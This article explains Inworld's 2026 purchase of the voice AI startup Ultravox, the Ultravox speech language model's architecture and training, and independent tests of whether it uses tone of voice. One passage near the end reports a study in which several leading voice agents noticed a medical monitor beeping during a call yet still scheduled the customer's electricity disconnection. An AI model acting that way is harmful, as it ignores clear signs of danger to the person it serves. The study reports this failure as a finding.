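# Inworld's acquisition of the voice AI startup Ultravox

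## The acquisition and the two companies

Inworld is an American software company that sells computer-generated voices and runs AI models for the makers of consumer apps. Ultravox, a Seattle startup known until 2025 as Fixie, develops a language model that accepts speech directly. The startup also runs a platform for voice agents, software that can hold a spoken conversation and act during it, such as by looking up an order. Inworld announced on 30 September 2026 that it had bought Ultravox. On 2 October, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire covered the sale in *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld* (Stiffler, 2026). It reported that the price was undisclosed and that the purpose was to improve Inworld's real-time voice technology, which has to respond fast enough for live conversation.

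### What the companies disclosed

Nearly everything public about the terms comes from Inworld's own announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Inworld Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's product news. Inworld argued there that the two companies were strong in different parts of a conversation. It said Ultravox had worked on understanding speech, completing tasks and handling interruptions, while Inworld had highly ranked speech models and the infrastructure to run them for large numbers of users. Ultravox's website has a banner about the acquisition, which appears even above older posts such as Li's *UltraVAD is now open source! Introducing the first context-aware, audio-native endpointing model*. The banner gives the aim as faster speech-to-speech research and better voice agents. Vendors use "speech-to-speech" for any service that takes in speech and returns speech, even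 if its components pass text to one another.

Neither company has published the price. The only indication of it is the $17 million that Stiffler says Ultravox had raised from investors, which is a poor guide because some startups sell for many times what they raised and others for less.

Inworld wrote that the "Ultravox team members who have joined Inworld" would continue developing the platform, but did not say how many had joined or whether anyone stayed behind. The announcement lists Ultravox co-founder Zach Koch as the company's "former CEO" and gives no new position for him. His statement is the only explanation of the deal from the seller's side. He said that while working with Inworld on text-to-speech, he had seen a team that moved fast and shared his own team's commitment to real-time AI, and he thought Inworld was the right home for Ultravox. The announcement includes no statement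 from Inworld's chief executive, Kylan Gibbs.

The exact closing date is also unclear. On 30 September, Inworld described the purchase as already complete. A company timeline from December, also in Releasebot's collection, dates Ultravox's arrival to September but gives no day. Ultravox's website still used the Ultravox name in late November, and customers keep their existing accounts. Inworld has not said how long it will keep the name.

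On the day of the announcement, Inworld moved its voices built into Ultravox's platform to its newer speech model, Realtime TTS-2, at no extra cost and with no change to customers' code. It said that agents using another supplier's voice would see no change "today", but did not extend that commitment beyond that day. Inworld also said it would share more about its speech-to-speech plans in the coming weeks.

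Another voice AI company was acquired the same autumn as Ultravox. At the end of October, Dina (2026) reported in *Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental* that the speech technology company Deepgram had bought Daily, which makes Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents.

### One spoken request, step by step

Suppose a customer phones a shop and says, with some irritation, "Where is my order? The number is 4172." The standard way to build a voice agent for this call is a cascade, a chain of separate programs that each pass their result to the next.

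Software first estimates whether the incoming audio contains human speech and treats the caller's turn as over after a long enough silence. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then transcribes the recording. A text language model, the kind behind an ordinary chatbot, receives the transcript along with the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. That text doesn't include the order's status, so the model outputs a request to look up number 4172. Other software searches the shop's database and returns the result, and the model writes a reply, perhaps "It left our warehouse this morning and should reach you by six." Text-to-speech (TTS) turns the reply into audio, which goes back over the phone line.

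Each of those steps lengthens the silence before the caller hears anything. In an October 2026 product note in Releasebot's collection, Inworld divided this delay into turn detection, the language model, text-to-speech, the network and audio buffering before playback, and advised developers to measure each separately. Inworld estimates that people leave 0 to 300 milliseconds between turns in ordinary conversation, which leaves little time for all of these steps.

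A transcript also leaves out the irritation in a caller's voice, because it records words but not tone. Koch made this a central part of his pitch for Ultravox. In *Meet Ultravox*, Koch (2025) called the cascade a "Frankenstack" and complained that its delays add up, that emotion is lost when speech becomes text, and that every added service can break. He was selling the alternative, and some of his points are stronger than others. The point about tone is necessarily true of any system that passes along only a plain transcript. But a model that receives the audio doesn't automatically make good use of the tone in it. Koch wrote that Ultravox's model understood a speaker's tone and timing. Li described a related Ultravox model, which estimates when a speaker has finished, and wrote that the company was still training it to recognize intonation, pitch and pauses. The complaint about breakdowns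 is weaker, since a company that runs every part itself still has parts that can fail, though it has fewer outside suppliers to wait for when one does.

Cascades also have an advantage in reasoning. In a January 2026 post for Pipecat developers, Ultravox wrote that a cascade gives an agent the full reasoning power of the best text models, whereas speech-to-speech models often fall short when an agent has to follow complicated instructions or call tools reliably. In the shop example, a system that detects irritation but looks up the wrong order does not solve the caller's problem. Ultravox marketed its own model as avoiding this trade-off.

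Ultravox was known for its speech language model, a language model that accepts audio without first receiving a written transcript. The model takes a caller's audio and produces the text of a reply. When it was new, Willison (2024), in *Ultravox*, described it as in effect an openly licensed version of half of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that could both take in and produce speech, because Ultravox still needed a separate text-to-speech engine for its output. Inworld was known for making text-to-speech engines.

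The two companies fit together, though less neatly than the announcement suggests, because Inworld already had products for the rest of the chain. When it launched Realtime TTS-2 in May 2026, Inworld listed its own speech recognition, a router that picks a language model for each request, and a Realtime API that joins the pieces over a single connection. Inworld marketed that API in terms much like Koch's, complaining in a June 2026 post collected by Releasebot about cascades in which every component comes from a different vendor and every hop adds delay. Yet the API, as Inworld describes it elsewhere, combines speech recognition, a language model and text-to-speech in one session, so it is still a cascade, but with one vendor running the connections. Inworld's May list did not include a speech language model, which Ultravox had spent years building.

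### Ultravox: from Fixie to a speech platform

The company began in 2022 as Fixie.ai. AI Engineer's *Fixie.ai*, a profile on a conference organizer's site, lists Koch as co-founder and chief executive and Zhongqiang Huang, another co-founder, as chief research officer in 2025. Koch says they started before ChatGPT existed, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models and "agents" was not yet a buzzword. Fixie's first business was text-based agents. The team moved to speech well before the company changed its name. Koch wrote in June 2025 that Ultravox had been the team's full-time focus "for the past couple of years", which puts the move at around 2023. He credited the idea to Huang, whose doctoral work combined cognitive linguistics with speech processing, and who believed that people do not think in text and then speak.

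In June 2024, Fixie had the resulting model online, and people could call it from a web browser. Willison tried it and found it extremely impressive, mainly for how quickly it answered. The company released the code for training and running the model and has kept the model open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines.

Ultravox Realtime is the paid hosted service that the company built around the model. A developer writes instructions for an agent, picks a voice, uploads documents for the agent to draw on and connects it to outside tools such as an order database. Ultravox then runs the calls on its own servers. It manages the turn-taking, feeds the caller's audio to the model and uses a text-to-speech engine to speak the reply. Much of the rest of the service consists of telephone features. For example, an agent can transfer a call directly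 to a human operator, or brief the operator first so that the caller doesn't have to start again. In late 2025, the company added software for building voice features into mobile apps.

Ultravox advertised its platform at 5 cents a minute in January 2025 (Ultravox, 2025), and the price was the same in mid-2026. The first 30 minutes were free, and the pay-as-you-go plan allowed up to five simultaneous calls. For $100 a month, customers had no hard cap on simultaneous calls and could schedule outgoing ones.

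That cap mattered because a business that answers the phone has quiet hours and sudden rushes. According to Koch, the older pricing in the industry charged about $10 for each line a customer wanted to keep available. On 25 June 2025 he announced that Fixie.ai had become Ultravox AI, and in the same post he said the company was removing hard limits on simultaneous calls from all its paid plans. He argued that this was possible because Ultravox controlled everything from the speech model to the scheduling of its processors and could treat capacity as a shared pool. He also described Ultravox as a platform for the "messy, high-stakes conversations" that large companies have with their customers, over bad phone lines and in many accents.

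Demand for Ultravox grew fast in 2025, at least in relative terms. In a year-end note, the company reported that it had 18 times as many customers as at the end of 2024, that its busiest day was 38 times as large as the previous year's, and that usage set a new record on 235 days. It gave no starting numbers, so the size of the business is unclear. Ultravox says on its website that "thousands of companies" are building on the platform, but it doesn't separate those that pay from those that tried the free minutes. It also hasn't published revenue, so outsiders can't judge whether it sold from strength or because $17 million was no longer enough to compete.

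### Inworld: from game characters to consumer apps

Inworld's founders had been building software that people talk to for about a decade before they started the company. According to the December timeline in Releasebot's collection, the founding team released a voice assistant for Android phones before Siri reached the iPhone, then built API.ai, a toolkit that let other developers add conversation to their products. Google bought API.ai in 2016 and renamed it Dialogflow, which had more than a million developers by 2019. Members of the team later worked at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Inworld started in July 2021 and lists three co-founders: Gibbs as chief executive, Ilya Gelfenbeyn as executive chairman and Michael Ermolenko as chief technology officer.

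Their first market was video games. Game characters traditionally speak lines written in advance, and Inworld offered characters that could answer whatever a player said. A developer described a character in ordinary language, without programming, and Inworld's software generated the character's replies. In August 2022, Intel's investment arm and the venture firm Section 32 led a $50 million round for AI characters in games, entertainment and the shared virtual worlds known as the metaverse, according to Intel Capital's *Inworld AI Closes $50M Series A to Populate Video Games* (2022).

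Inworld raised another $50 million in 2023 from investors including Lightspeed Venture Partners, Stanford University and a fund co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its post about the round, *Becoming the best-funded startup in AI x Gaming*, Inworld said it was valued at half a billion dollars and had raised over $120 million in total. That total is about seven times what Ultravox ever raised. Microsoft agreed in November 2023 to work with Inworld on dialogue and story tools for games. In March 2024, two other large partners, Nvidia and the game publisher Ubisoft, gave demonstrations in which people spoke with characters built with Inworld's technology.

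Inworld first offered voice as an addition to its game characters. GamesBeat's *Inworld AI launches Inworld Voice to generate game character voices* describes an early product with 58 voices, intended for game makers. Inworld aimed at a wider market with TTS-1, its first speech model under its present naming, in June 2025. GamesBeat's *Inworld AI launches TTS-1 text-to-speech AI model* still listed gaming avatars first among its uses, but added AI companions and virtual assistants, and Inworld pitched the model to developers in any business. Outside observers took longer to look beyond games. Nevatia (2025), in *Inworld AI*, a company profile updated that July, began the case for Inworld with the economics of game development. The profile said that budgets had risen to $100 million a title, and that off-the-shelf tools had made parts of development easier but had changed content creation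 little.

A year later, games were only a small part of Inworld's business. It was selling voices, speech recognition and hosting for other companies' open language models, mostly to makers of consumer apps. Inworld lists as customers Status, a social app from the startup Wishroll, and Bible Chat, which has roughly 800,000 daily users. Such apps are free or charge small subscriptions, so each conversation has to cost very little. In June 2026 Inworld cut its prices by more than half for most developers and quoted Gibbs as saying that cost was "the first thing standing in these developers' way". By December, according to the timeline in Releasebot's collection, consumer apps accounted for 99.5% of the tokens (the small units of text that language models process) that Inworld served. Their share of revenue may differ.

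Inworld seems to have changed its business without raising much new outside money. In May 2026 it reported total funding of more than $125 million, barely above the figure from when it focused on games, and its half-billion-dollar valuation also dates from that period.

Koch had built Ultravox for companies that answer the phone. Two weeks after announcing the purchase, Inworld wrote that "Consumer AI is all we do". The mismatch is partly a matter of definition, because Inworld counts customer support, sales and phone agents among the "consumer-facing applications" it serves, alongside companions and language tutors. A shop's phone line qualifies because the caller is a consumer. But the buyers are different people with different concerns. A call center manager worries about a sudden rush of calls, while an app maker worries about whether an hour of talk costs less than a subscriber pays.

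### Supplier and customer before the sale

The two companies had done business publicly since 21 January 2026, when Ultravox (2026) announced that agents on its platform could speak with voices from TTS-1.5, the model Inworld had released that month. Developers could choose from Inworld's ready-made voices in 15 languages or use custom voices they had already made with Inworld. Inworld thus became a supplier of voices, the one part that Ultravox did not make itself. Ultravox already offered voices from two competing speech companies, ElevenLabs and Cartesia, at the same price of 5 cents a minute.

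To encourage customers to try Inworld voices, Ultravox credited their accounts with $1 for every 60 minutes of calls using those voices between the launch and the end of February, up to $100. Sixty minutes cost $3 at the standard rate, so the credit was worth a third off, and a customer needed 100 hours of calls to earn the maximum. Ultravox did not say which of the two companies paid for the credits.

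The purchase came a little over eight months after that launch, and both sides traced it to the partnership. Inworld wrote that working together had shown it how the two technologies complemented each other, a standard claim for a buyer, though Inworld had months of shared customers to judge by. One of those customers, Equal AI, is building an assistant that manages its Indian users' phone calls. In the announcement, as collected by Releasebot, its chief executive, Akhilesh Damaraju, said that the company had been working with Inworld's voice technology before the acquisition, and called the combination with Ultravox's platform "a natural next step".

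## How the Ultravox model understands speech

Ultravox's speech language model consists of three neural networks connected in sequence. An audio encoder turns sound into lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those lists into a form that a text language model, called the backbone, can process, and the backbone generates the reply. Ultravox designed the projector itself. The encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech recognition system, and the backbone is an existing model such as Meta's Llama.

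### From a caller's voice to a written reply

Whisper has an encoder, which analyzes a recording, and a decoder, which writes a transcript from that analysis. Ultravox uses only the encoder, so its model doesn't have to write a transcript before it replies.

A text model can take in sound this way because it calculates only with vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, and never directly with letters. Software splits text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. The projector turns sound into vectors of the same length, and the backbone can then process them as if they had come from words.

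In the shop example, the prompt would contain a marker where a cascade puts the transcript. According to Ultravox's model card for v0.7, the December 2025 version, software replaces this marker with the vectors made from the audio. The backbone then processes text and sound as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

The documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lists the Ultravox model's default settings. Suppose a caller takes three seconds to say "Where is my order? The number is 4172."

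1. The recording holds 16,000 measurements per second, or 48,000 in all.
2. Software summarizes them in 100 slices per second, each describing how strong the sound is at different frequencies. That makes 300 slices.
3. The encoder halves the number of slices and analyzes each in the context of the others. Its output is 150 frames, and each frame is a list of 1,280 numbers.
4. The projector joins every eight neighboring frames into one long list. Since 150 is not a multiple of eight, it first adds two empty frames. The result is 19 lists of 10,240 numbers.
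5. Two trained layers inside the projector compress each list and then bring it to the length of the backbone's own token vectors.

The backbone therefore receives ⌈150 / 8⌉ = 19 vectors, where the brackets mean rounding up. As text, the same sentence would take roughly a dozen tokens. The rate is 6.25 vectors per second of audio. According to vLLM's figures, the encoder can take at most 30 seconds of sound at once, which become 1,500 frames and then 188 vectors. Software cuts longer recordings into 30-second pieces.

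Joining the frames shortens the input, so the language model needs less computation. But each vector then has to represent 160 milliseconds of sound, about the length of a short syllable.

A separate text-to-speech engine speaks the reply, so any irritation the model detects in a caller's voice can affect the agent's voice only through the text the model writes. In 2024, the Ultravox card for v0.3 announced a plan to change this by having a future version generate audio tokens, which another program could turn into sound. The *Model Card for Ultravox* for v0.6 repeated the plan in 2025, but v0.7 still produced text.

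Ultravox used the same projector design in UltraVAD, its model for judging when a speaker has finished. *Sunflower-Speech*, an outside project, combined the design with a Whisper encoder trained on ten Ugandan languages and a backbone adapted to Ugandan languages.

### How Ultravox trains the model

An untrained projector produces vectors that the backbone can't use. Training has to adjust the projector until the vectors from a recording have the same effect on the backbone as the words spoken in it.

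Ultravox's training data starts with speech recognition datasets, which pair recordings with transcripts. According to the v0.7 model card, the Llama 3.1 8B model then generated a continuation for each transcript, meaning text that could plausibly follow it. (The model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, hence "8B".) The training data also includes speech translation data and recordings of noise.

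During training, the backbone runs twice on each example, once with the transcript as text and once with the audio vectors in its place. Each run then processes the same continuation and, at every position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the projector to bring the audio run closer to the text run. This method is called knowledge distillation, and the text run is the teacher.

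The model card describes the objective in words, as matching the outputs of the text-based backbone. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

L = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log [ pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ]

Here N is the number of positions in the continuation, t is one of those positions and v is one token in the model's vocabulary. The teacher gives that token probability pₜ(v), and the audio run gives it qₜ(v). The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two runs give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

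Suppose that after reading the transcript, the backbone gives a 70% probability to "Your" as the next word and 30% to "Let". If the audio run gives 50% to each, this position contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the audio run also gives 70% and 30%, the position contributes nothing.

Ultravox's documents differ on which parts of the model it trains. According to the README in its code repository, Ultravox trained only the projector and kept the encoder and backbone frozen, meaning that their parameters stayed fixed. The README's training figures are for v0.4, which took two to three hours to train on eight Nvidia H100 processors. According to the model cards for v0.6 and v0.7, Ultravox also fine-tunes the Whisper encoder but keeps the backbone frozen.

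The formula also penalizes the model for letting a speaker's tone of voice change its reply. A friendly and a furious recording of "Where is my order?" have the same transcript, so the teacher's probabilities are the same for both. The loss is therefore lowest when the model responds to both callers in exactly the same way.

### From Llama to GLM

Because the backbone stays frozen, Ultravox can replace it without starting again. A new text model needs a newly trained projector, but the README says that a developer can otherwise keep the training setup and change the name of the base model. To some extent, a developer can also fine-tune the backbone to add knowledge and keep the existing projector. The v0.7 release holds 0.7 billion parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as its backbone, which users obtain separately.

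Freezing the text model also prevents it from losing some of its skill at reasoning or following instructions, which can happen when a text model learns to handle sound. Koch (2025), in *Introducing Ultravox v0.5*, put this benefit at the center of the company's approach. However, the audio vectors can still be a worse input than clean text.

| Version | Date | Backbones | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
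| First public version | June 2024 | Llama 3 | Speech input, text output |
| v0.3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Used the small version of Whisper |
| v0.4.1 | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral NeMo | Launched together with the hosted service |
| v0.5 | February 2025 | Llama models, including Llama 3.3 70B | From 15 languages to 42 |
| v0.6 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B | More Hindi data, training on noise |
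| v0.7 | December 2025 | GLM 4.6 | A much larger backbone |

Progress on speech has been partly separate from progress on the backbone. The v0.6 release focused mainly on speech. Additional training data cut the share of words that the 8B model got wrong on a Hindi test from 29.7% to 10.3%, while its error rate on German rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.6%.

The v0.7 release mainly changed the backbone. Customers liked the service's speed but wanted agents that followed instructions better and called tools more reliably. Ultravox compared the leading open-weight models and chose GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 355 billion parameters. GLM divides each layer into 160 smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs far less computation than its total size suggests. A variant built on its successor, GLM 4.7, has since followed.

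A new backbone also changes how existing agents behave. When Ultravox made v0.7 the default in December 2025, it warned customers that they might have to adjust their prompts. The company kept the Llama version available but withdrew the Qwen version, which few customers used and which did worse than GLM in the company's tests (Ultravox, 2025).

### Billa's test of direct audio input

Ultravox has long presented direct audio input as a way to keep the tone that a transcript loses. In January 2026, it told developers that switching from a cascade would give them "preserved vocal nuance". But a version of the README from around mid-2025 said that the model would understand timing and emotion "in the future".

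The most detailed independent test of the claim is *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, February 2026), which tested whether speech language models behave differently from a cascade that transcribes the speech first. The study covered four such models, including Ultravox v0.6 on the Llama 3.1 8B backbone.

Billa began with a definition of what audio could add. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. The *acoustic surplus* of the task is

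ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

I(A;Y) is the mutual information between the audio and the answer, a measure of how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(T;Y) is the same measure for the transcript. Since software makes the transcript from the audio, the transcript can't contain more information about the answer than the audio, so the surplus is never below zero.

An accurate transcript is enough to find the order number in "The number is 4172", so the surplus is close to zero. Billa calls such tasks text-sufficient. Now suppose a caller says "Great, thanks" and is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. The transcript is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which the caller is. If the tone always does, the surplus is one bit.

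Billa hypothesized that on text-sufficient tasks, a speech language model and a cascade with the same backbone should give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Matching the backbone is the main advance over earlier comparisons. If one system uses Llama and the other uses Qwen, they may disagree because the two language models reason differently, even if both systems extract the same words from the audio. Billa therefore compared Ultravox with a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B.

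Ultravox and its matched cascade turned out to be very similar. Billa measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the two systems give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.93 for sorting news stories into four topics. If each topic came up equally often, the two systems would have given the same answer for about 95 stories in 100.

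| Task | Ultravox accuracy | Accuracy of the strongest cascade | Kappa, Ultravox and matched cascade | Same wrong answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.3% | 85.0% | 0.93 | 96% |
| Commonsense questions | 70.5% | 79.3% | 0.78 | 85% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 85.3% | 88.5% | 0.75 | only one wrong answer possible |
| Emotion | 39.8% | 51.8% | 0.52 | 68% |
| Sarcasm | 57.7% | 60.0% | 0.55 | only one wrong answer possible |

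The strongest cascade in the table used a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the two accuracy columns don't isolate the effect of audio. Ultravox agreed more closely with the Llama cascade, which shares its backbone. On commonsense questions, its kappa was 0.78 with the Llama cascade and 0.65 with the Qwen one. Its error rate on those questions was also statistically indistinguishable from the Llama cascade's.

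The shared mistakes are stronger evidence than the shared correct answers, because two good systems will often both be right. When Ultravox and the cascade were both wrong about a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three wrong topics. In 81% of those cases the transcription was correct, so the error came from the backbone's reasoning. For example, both filed a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song under business instead of science and technology. In other cases both misheard the same word. They turned "a mountie" into "Amante", lost the hint about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox's encoder and the cascade's speech recognition both come from the Whisper family, which helps explain these shared mishearings.

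A system that hears the words correctly and reasons with Llama should give Llama's answers. Ultravox did this without the transcription step, so the results don't count against it as a way of understanding words. They also fit the training objective, which rewards the model for copying what its backbone does with a transcript. Not all speech language models match their cascades this closely. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its own matched cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks.

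### Emotion and sarcasm

A task can show whether a model uses tone only if the audio carries information that the transcript lacks. Billa included two such tasks, both with recordings of human actors. In one, a model had to identify which of seven emotions was expressed in lines from the sitcom *Friends*, and in the other it had to decide whether a line from a television show was sarcastic.

Ultravox and its matched cascade did diverge here, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.55, but this doesn't seem to have helped Ultravox. It named the right emotion in 39.8% of the lines, while the strongest cascade reached 51.8% from transcripts alone. On sarcasm, where guessing would get about half right, Ultravox scored 57.7% and the cascade 60.0%.

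Some of the gap on emotion may come from the difference in backbones, since the Qwen cascade also beat Ultravox by almost nine points on commonsense questions, where tone is irrelevant. A cleaner test would compare Ultravox's accuracy on emotion with the Llama cascade's. Still, a model that could make good use of tone should have clearly outperformed any model that reads only a transcript, and Ultravox did not.

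Billa wrote that all the downloadable speech models did worse than the cascades on these two tasks, but in the study's own figures, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal scored 61.0% on sarcasm, one point above the best cascade. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not downloadable, scored 68.1%. It may have used the actors' voices, or its language model may be better at recognizing sarcastic wording. Billa couldn't build a matched cascade for it, so the reason for its higher score is unclear.

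### What happens inside the model

Billa also looked for the reason inside Ultravox. A language model processes its vectors in a series of layers, and Billa trained simple statistical models to recover the loudness and pitch of the original sound from the vectors at several layers. Loudness was easy to recover throughout, with scores of 0.86 at the backbone's input and 0.83 at its last layer (1 would be perfect). Pitch was harder to recover, and its score fell from 0.37 to 0.31. The pitch score was 0.67 in Whisper's last layer, which suggests that much of the information about pitch is lost before the backbone receives the audio. The comparison is rough, because one Ultravox vector covers eight Whisper frames.

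Another technique, the logit lens, translates the numbers in a middle layer into the words that the model would output if it stopped there. At the audio positions in Ultravox, almost no words from the transcript appeared in the early layers. By the last layer, 34% of the decoded tokens also occurred in the transcript. The decoded text was recognizable but inexact. For example, a recording that mentioned the House of Commons on April 27th 1992 came out as "the House of Commons in July".

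To test whether this inner text could fully explain the model's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama as if it were a transcript. On news topics, that copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94, since a few keywords are enough to tell a sports story from a business story. The kappa was only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on commonsense questions, where losing a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Ultravox evidently uses more than the rough text that the logit lens can decode, though the rest may also be information about the words.

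The last experiment removed information from the model while it was running. Billa used a method called LEACE, which finds and deletes the directions in a model's vectors that a linear statistical model could use to predict some property. Deleting the directions that predicted an utterance's first word reduced Ultravox's accuracy from 82.9% to 0.0% on news topics and from 86.1% to 0.0% on sentiment. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 78.9% and 84.6%. Billa concluded that the model's answers depend causally on an internal representation of text.

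That conclusion is probably right, but the drop to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Sentiment has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the caller's words could still guess right about half the time. A score of zero implies that the model stopped giving usable answers. Billa applied the deletion at every step, including while the model was writing its reply, and any language model needs information about text to write. A gentler deletion, aimed at the sequence of characters, left Ultravox at 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense questions.

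Deleting pitch and loudness is more directly relevant to Ultravox's claim. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 37.7% on emotion and from 57.2% to 53.2% on sarcasm. Billa interpreted the small drops as a sign that the model retains acoustic information but makes little use of it. This is plausible, but the experiment could delete only information stored in a simple, linear form. Accuracy on emotion was also sensitive to other deletions, and fell to 18.9% when Billa deleted random directions.

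### Noise and synthetic voices

Ultravox also argues that direct audio copes better with bad phone lines. In February 2025, Koch wrote that early results showed v0.5 outperforming cascades in noisy places and with poor microphones, and promised a more detailed report.

Billa found the opposite in a study that mixed the recordings with the babble of other voices at several volumes. At the loudest setting, where the babble was as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the text-sufficient tasks. The speech language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini beat the cascade on sentiment by two points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 in the babble.

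Billa credited Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. This can't be the whole explanation for Ultravox, whose encoder is also a version of Whisper. The difference probably arises after the encoder, either in Whisper's decoder, which Ultravox leaves out, or in the projector. Part of the loss could be intended behavior. Ultravox trained v0.6 to output a special string when it can't make out clear speech, and that string would be an error on a test where the answer should be a topic or a sentiment. On a phone call, asking the caller to repeat something is often better than guessing.

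A Korean experiment had the opposite result from Billa's. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a speech language model, with a cascade of Whisper and nearly the same backbone. The speech language model answered questions better at every level of noise, and its lead was largest when the noise was strongest. The study tested only one speech language model and called the finding preliminary, but it shows that Billa's result on noise doesn't hold for every model and language.

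Billa's recordings may also have favored the cascades. The text-sufficient tasks used six synthetic voices, which speak more clearly and evenly than most callers. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) found that a cascade correctly answered 100% of questions about facts stated in a recording when the speech was synthetic, but 72.3% when it was natural. The errors were mostly in names, such as "Monterey" transcribed as "Ontario". In that study, a cascade's apparent lead over a speech language model disappeared with natural speech.

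A company that answers phones has to handle many names and accents, so Billa's accuracy figures for clean speech probably overstate how well cascades would perform there. The finding about tone is less affected because the emotion and sarcasm tests used natural speech.

### Later tests

Billa tested v0.6 with its smallest backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, but customers now get v0.7 by default, and nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison on it. The v0.7 backbone, GLM 4.6, is more than forty times as large and reasons much better. However, the v0.7 model card describes the same training objective, in which the model learns to imitate a text model that is given a transcript. A larger backbone alone is therefore unlikely to change how much the model uses tone.

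*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested v0.7 on recordings of 12 people making 100 requests with natural hesitations and corrections, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. A request counted as completed only if the agent called exactly the right tools with the right details. Ultravox completed 41 of the 100 requests, and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45.

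When speakers corrected themselves in mid-sentence, Ultravox succeeded in 35% of cases and the cascade in 18%. The cascade did better when speakers abandoned a sentence and started again, with 50% to Ultravox's 25%. Both groups of cases were small and the systems used different backbones, so neither gap is strong evidence about the effect of direct audio input. The test also measured whether the systems made the right tool calls, not whether they were sensitive to tone. At the least, v0.7 had no overall advantage on this test from processing people's real voices directly.

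*VoxSafeBench* (2026) summarizes several studies of other models that suggest Ultravox's difficulty with tone is common. In one, audio models tended to answer "neutral" when the words gave no hint of emotion, and performed close to chance when they had only the voice to go on. Another found that the middle layers of such models gradually suppress signals about tone in favor of content.

Many newer models detect such signals but often don't act on them. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems in September 2026 on 183 scenarios in which the words stayed the same and only the sound changed. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway. For 23 of the systems, Mangla could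 compare performance on the audio with performance on a written transcript. Only 11 of those changed their actions in response to the audio more than a words-only cascade did. The test's nine live voice services came from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, so Ultravox's hosted platform was not among them.

Most of the recordings in that test were synthetic, and another AI model, whose judgments often differed from people's, approved most of them. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. But poor recordings are unlikely to explain the systems' failures on sounds they had correctly identified.

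Mangla also found a partial remedy that developers can use now. For the four leading systems, hearing the caller's emotion improved decisions only when the instructions said how to respond to it, such as by offering a hardship review to a sobbing customer in debt. Without such a rule, the audio did not detectably improve decisions on emotional calls. A business that wants its agent to treat angry callers differently should write that into the prompt, though this can help only if the model detects the anger.

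Detecting tone depends on training, and Billa proposed several changes to it. One is to train the model on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading, and reward it for telling them apart. Ultravox's current objective rewards the model for treating them alike. *ParaBridge* (2026) also addresses how to connect what a model perceives in a voice with how it replies, and its evaluation includes a score for how well a reply uses cues in the audio.

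Ultravox's work on noise suggests that targeted training could teach its models to use information that a transcript leaves out. Before v0.6, the models never flagged a recording that contained only noise. After Ultravox added noise to the training data, the 8B version flagged 97% of noise-only recordings and 46% of recordings with unintelligible speech. So the design can carry such information, at least when the signal is as obvious as noise. Anger and hesitation are subtler, and the model cards for v0.6 and v0.7 list no test of either.

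## How a voice agent decides when to speak

People often start talking before the other person has stopped. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. When one speaker handed over to the other without an interruption, the new speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the previous one finished. Most voice agents can't do this because they wait for the caller to go quiet and then estimate whether the caller has finished or is only pausing.

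*UltraVAD* (2025), the post that introduced Ultravox's turn-taking model, divides turn-taking into three parts. Endpointing is deciding whether a speaker has finished. Interruption handling is distinguishing a real attempt to break in from a backchannel, a sound such as "uh-huh" that only shows the listener is following. Multi-party turn-taking is keeping track of several speakers. The UltraVAD model deals with endpointing.

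### Why silence is not enough

The simplest endpointing method is the silence rule from the shop example. Voice activity detection (VAD) scores short slices of audio for human speech, and the turn ends after enough consecutive slices contain none. On Ultravox's platform, each slice is 32 milliseconds long.

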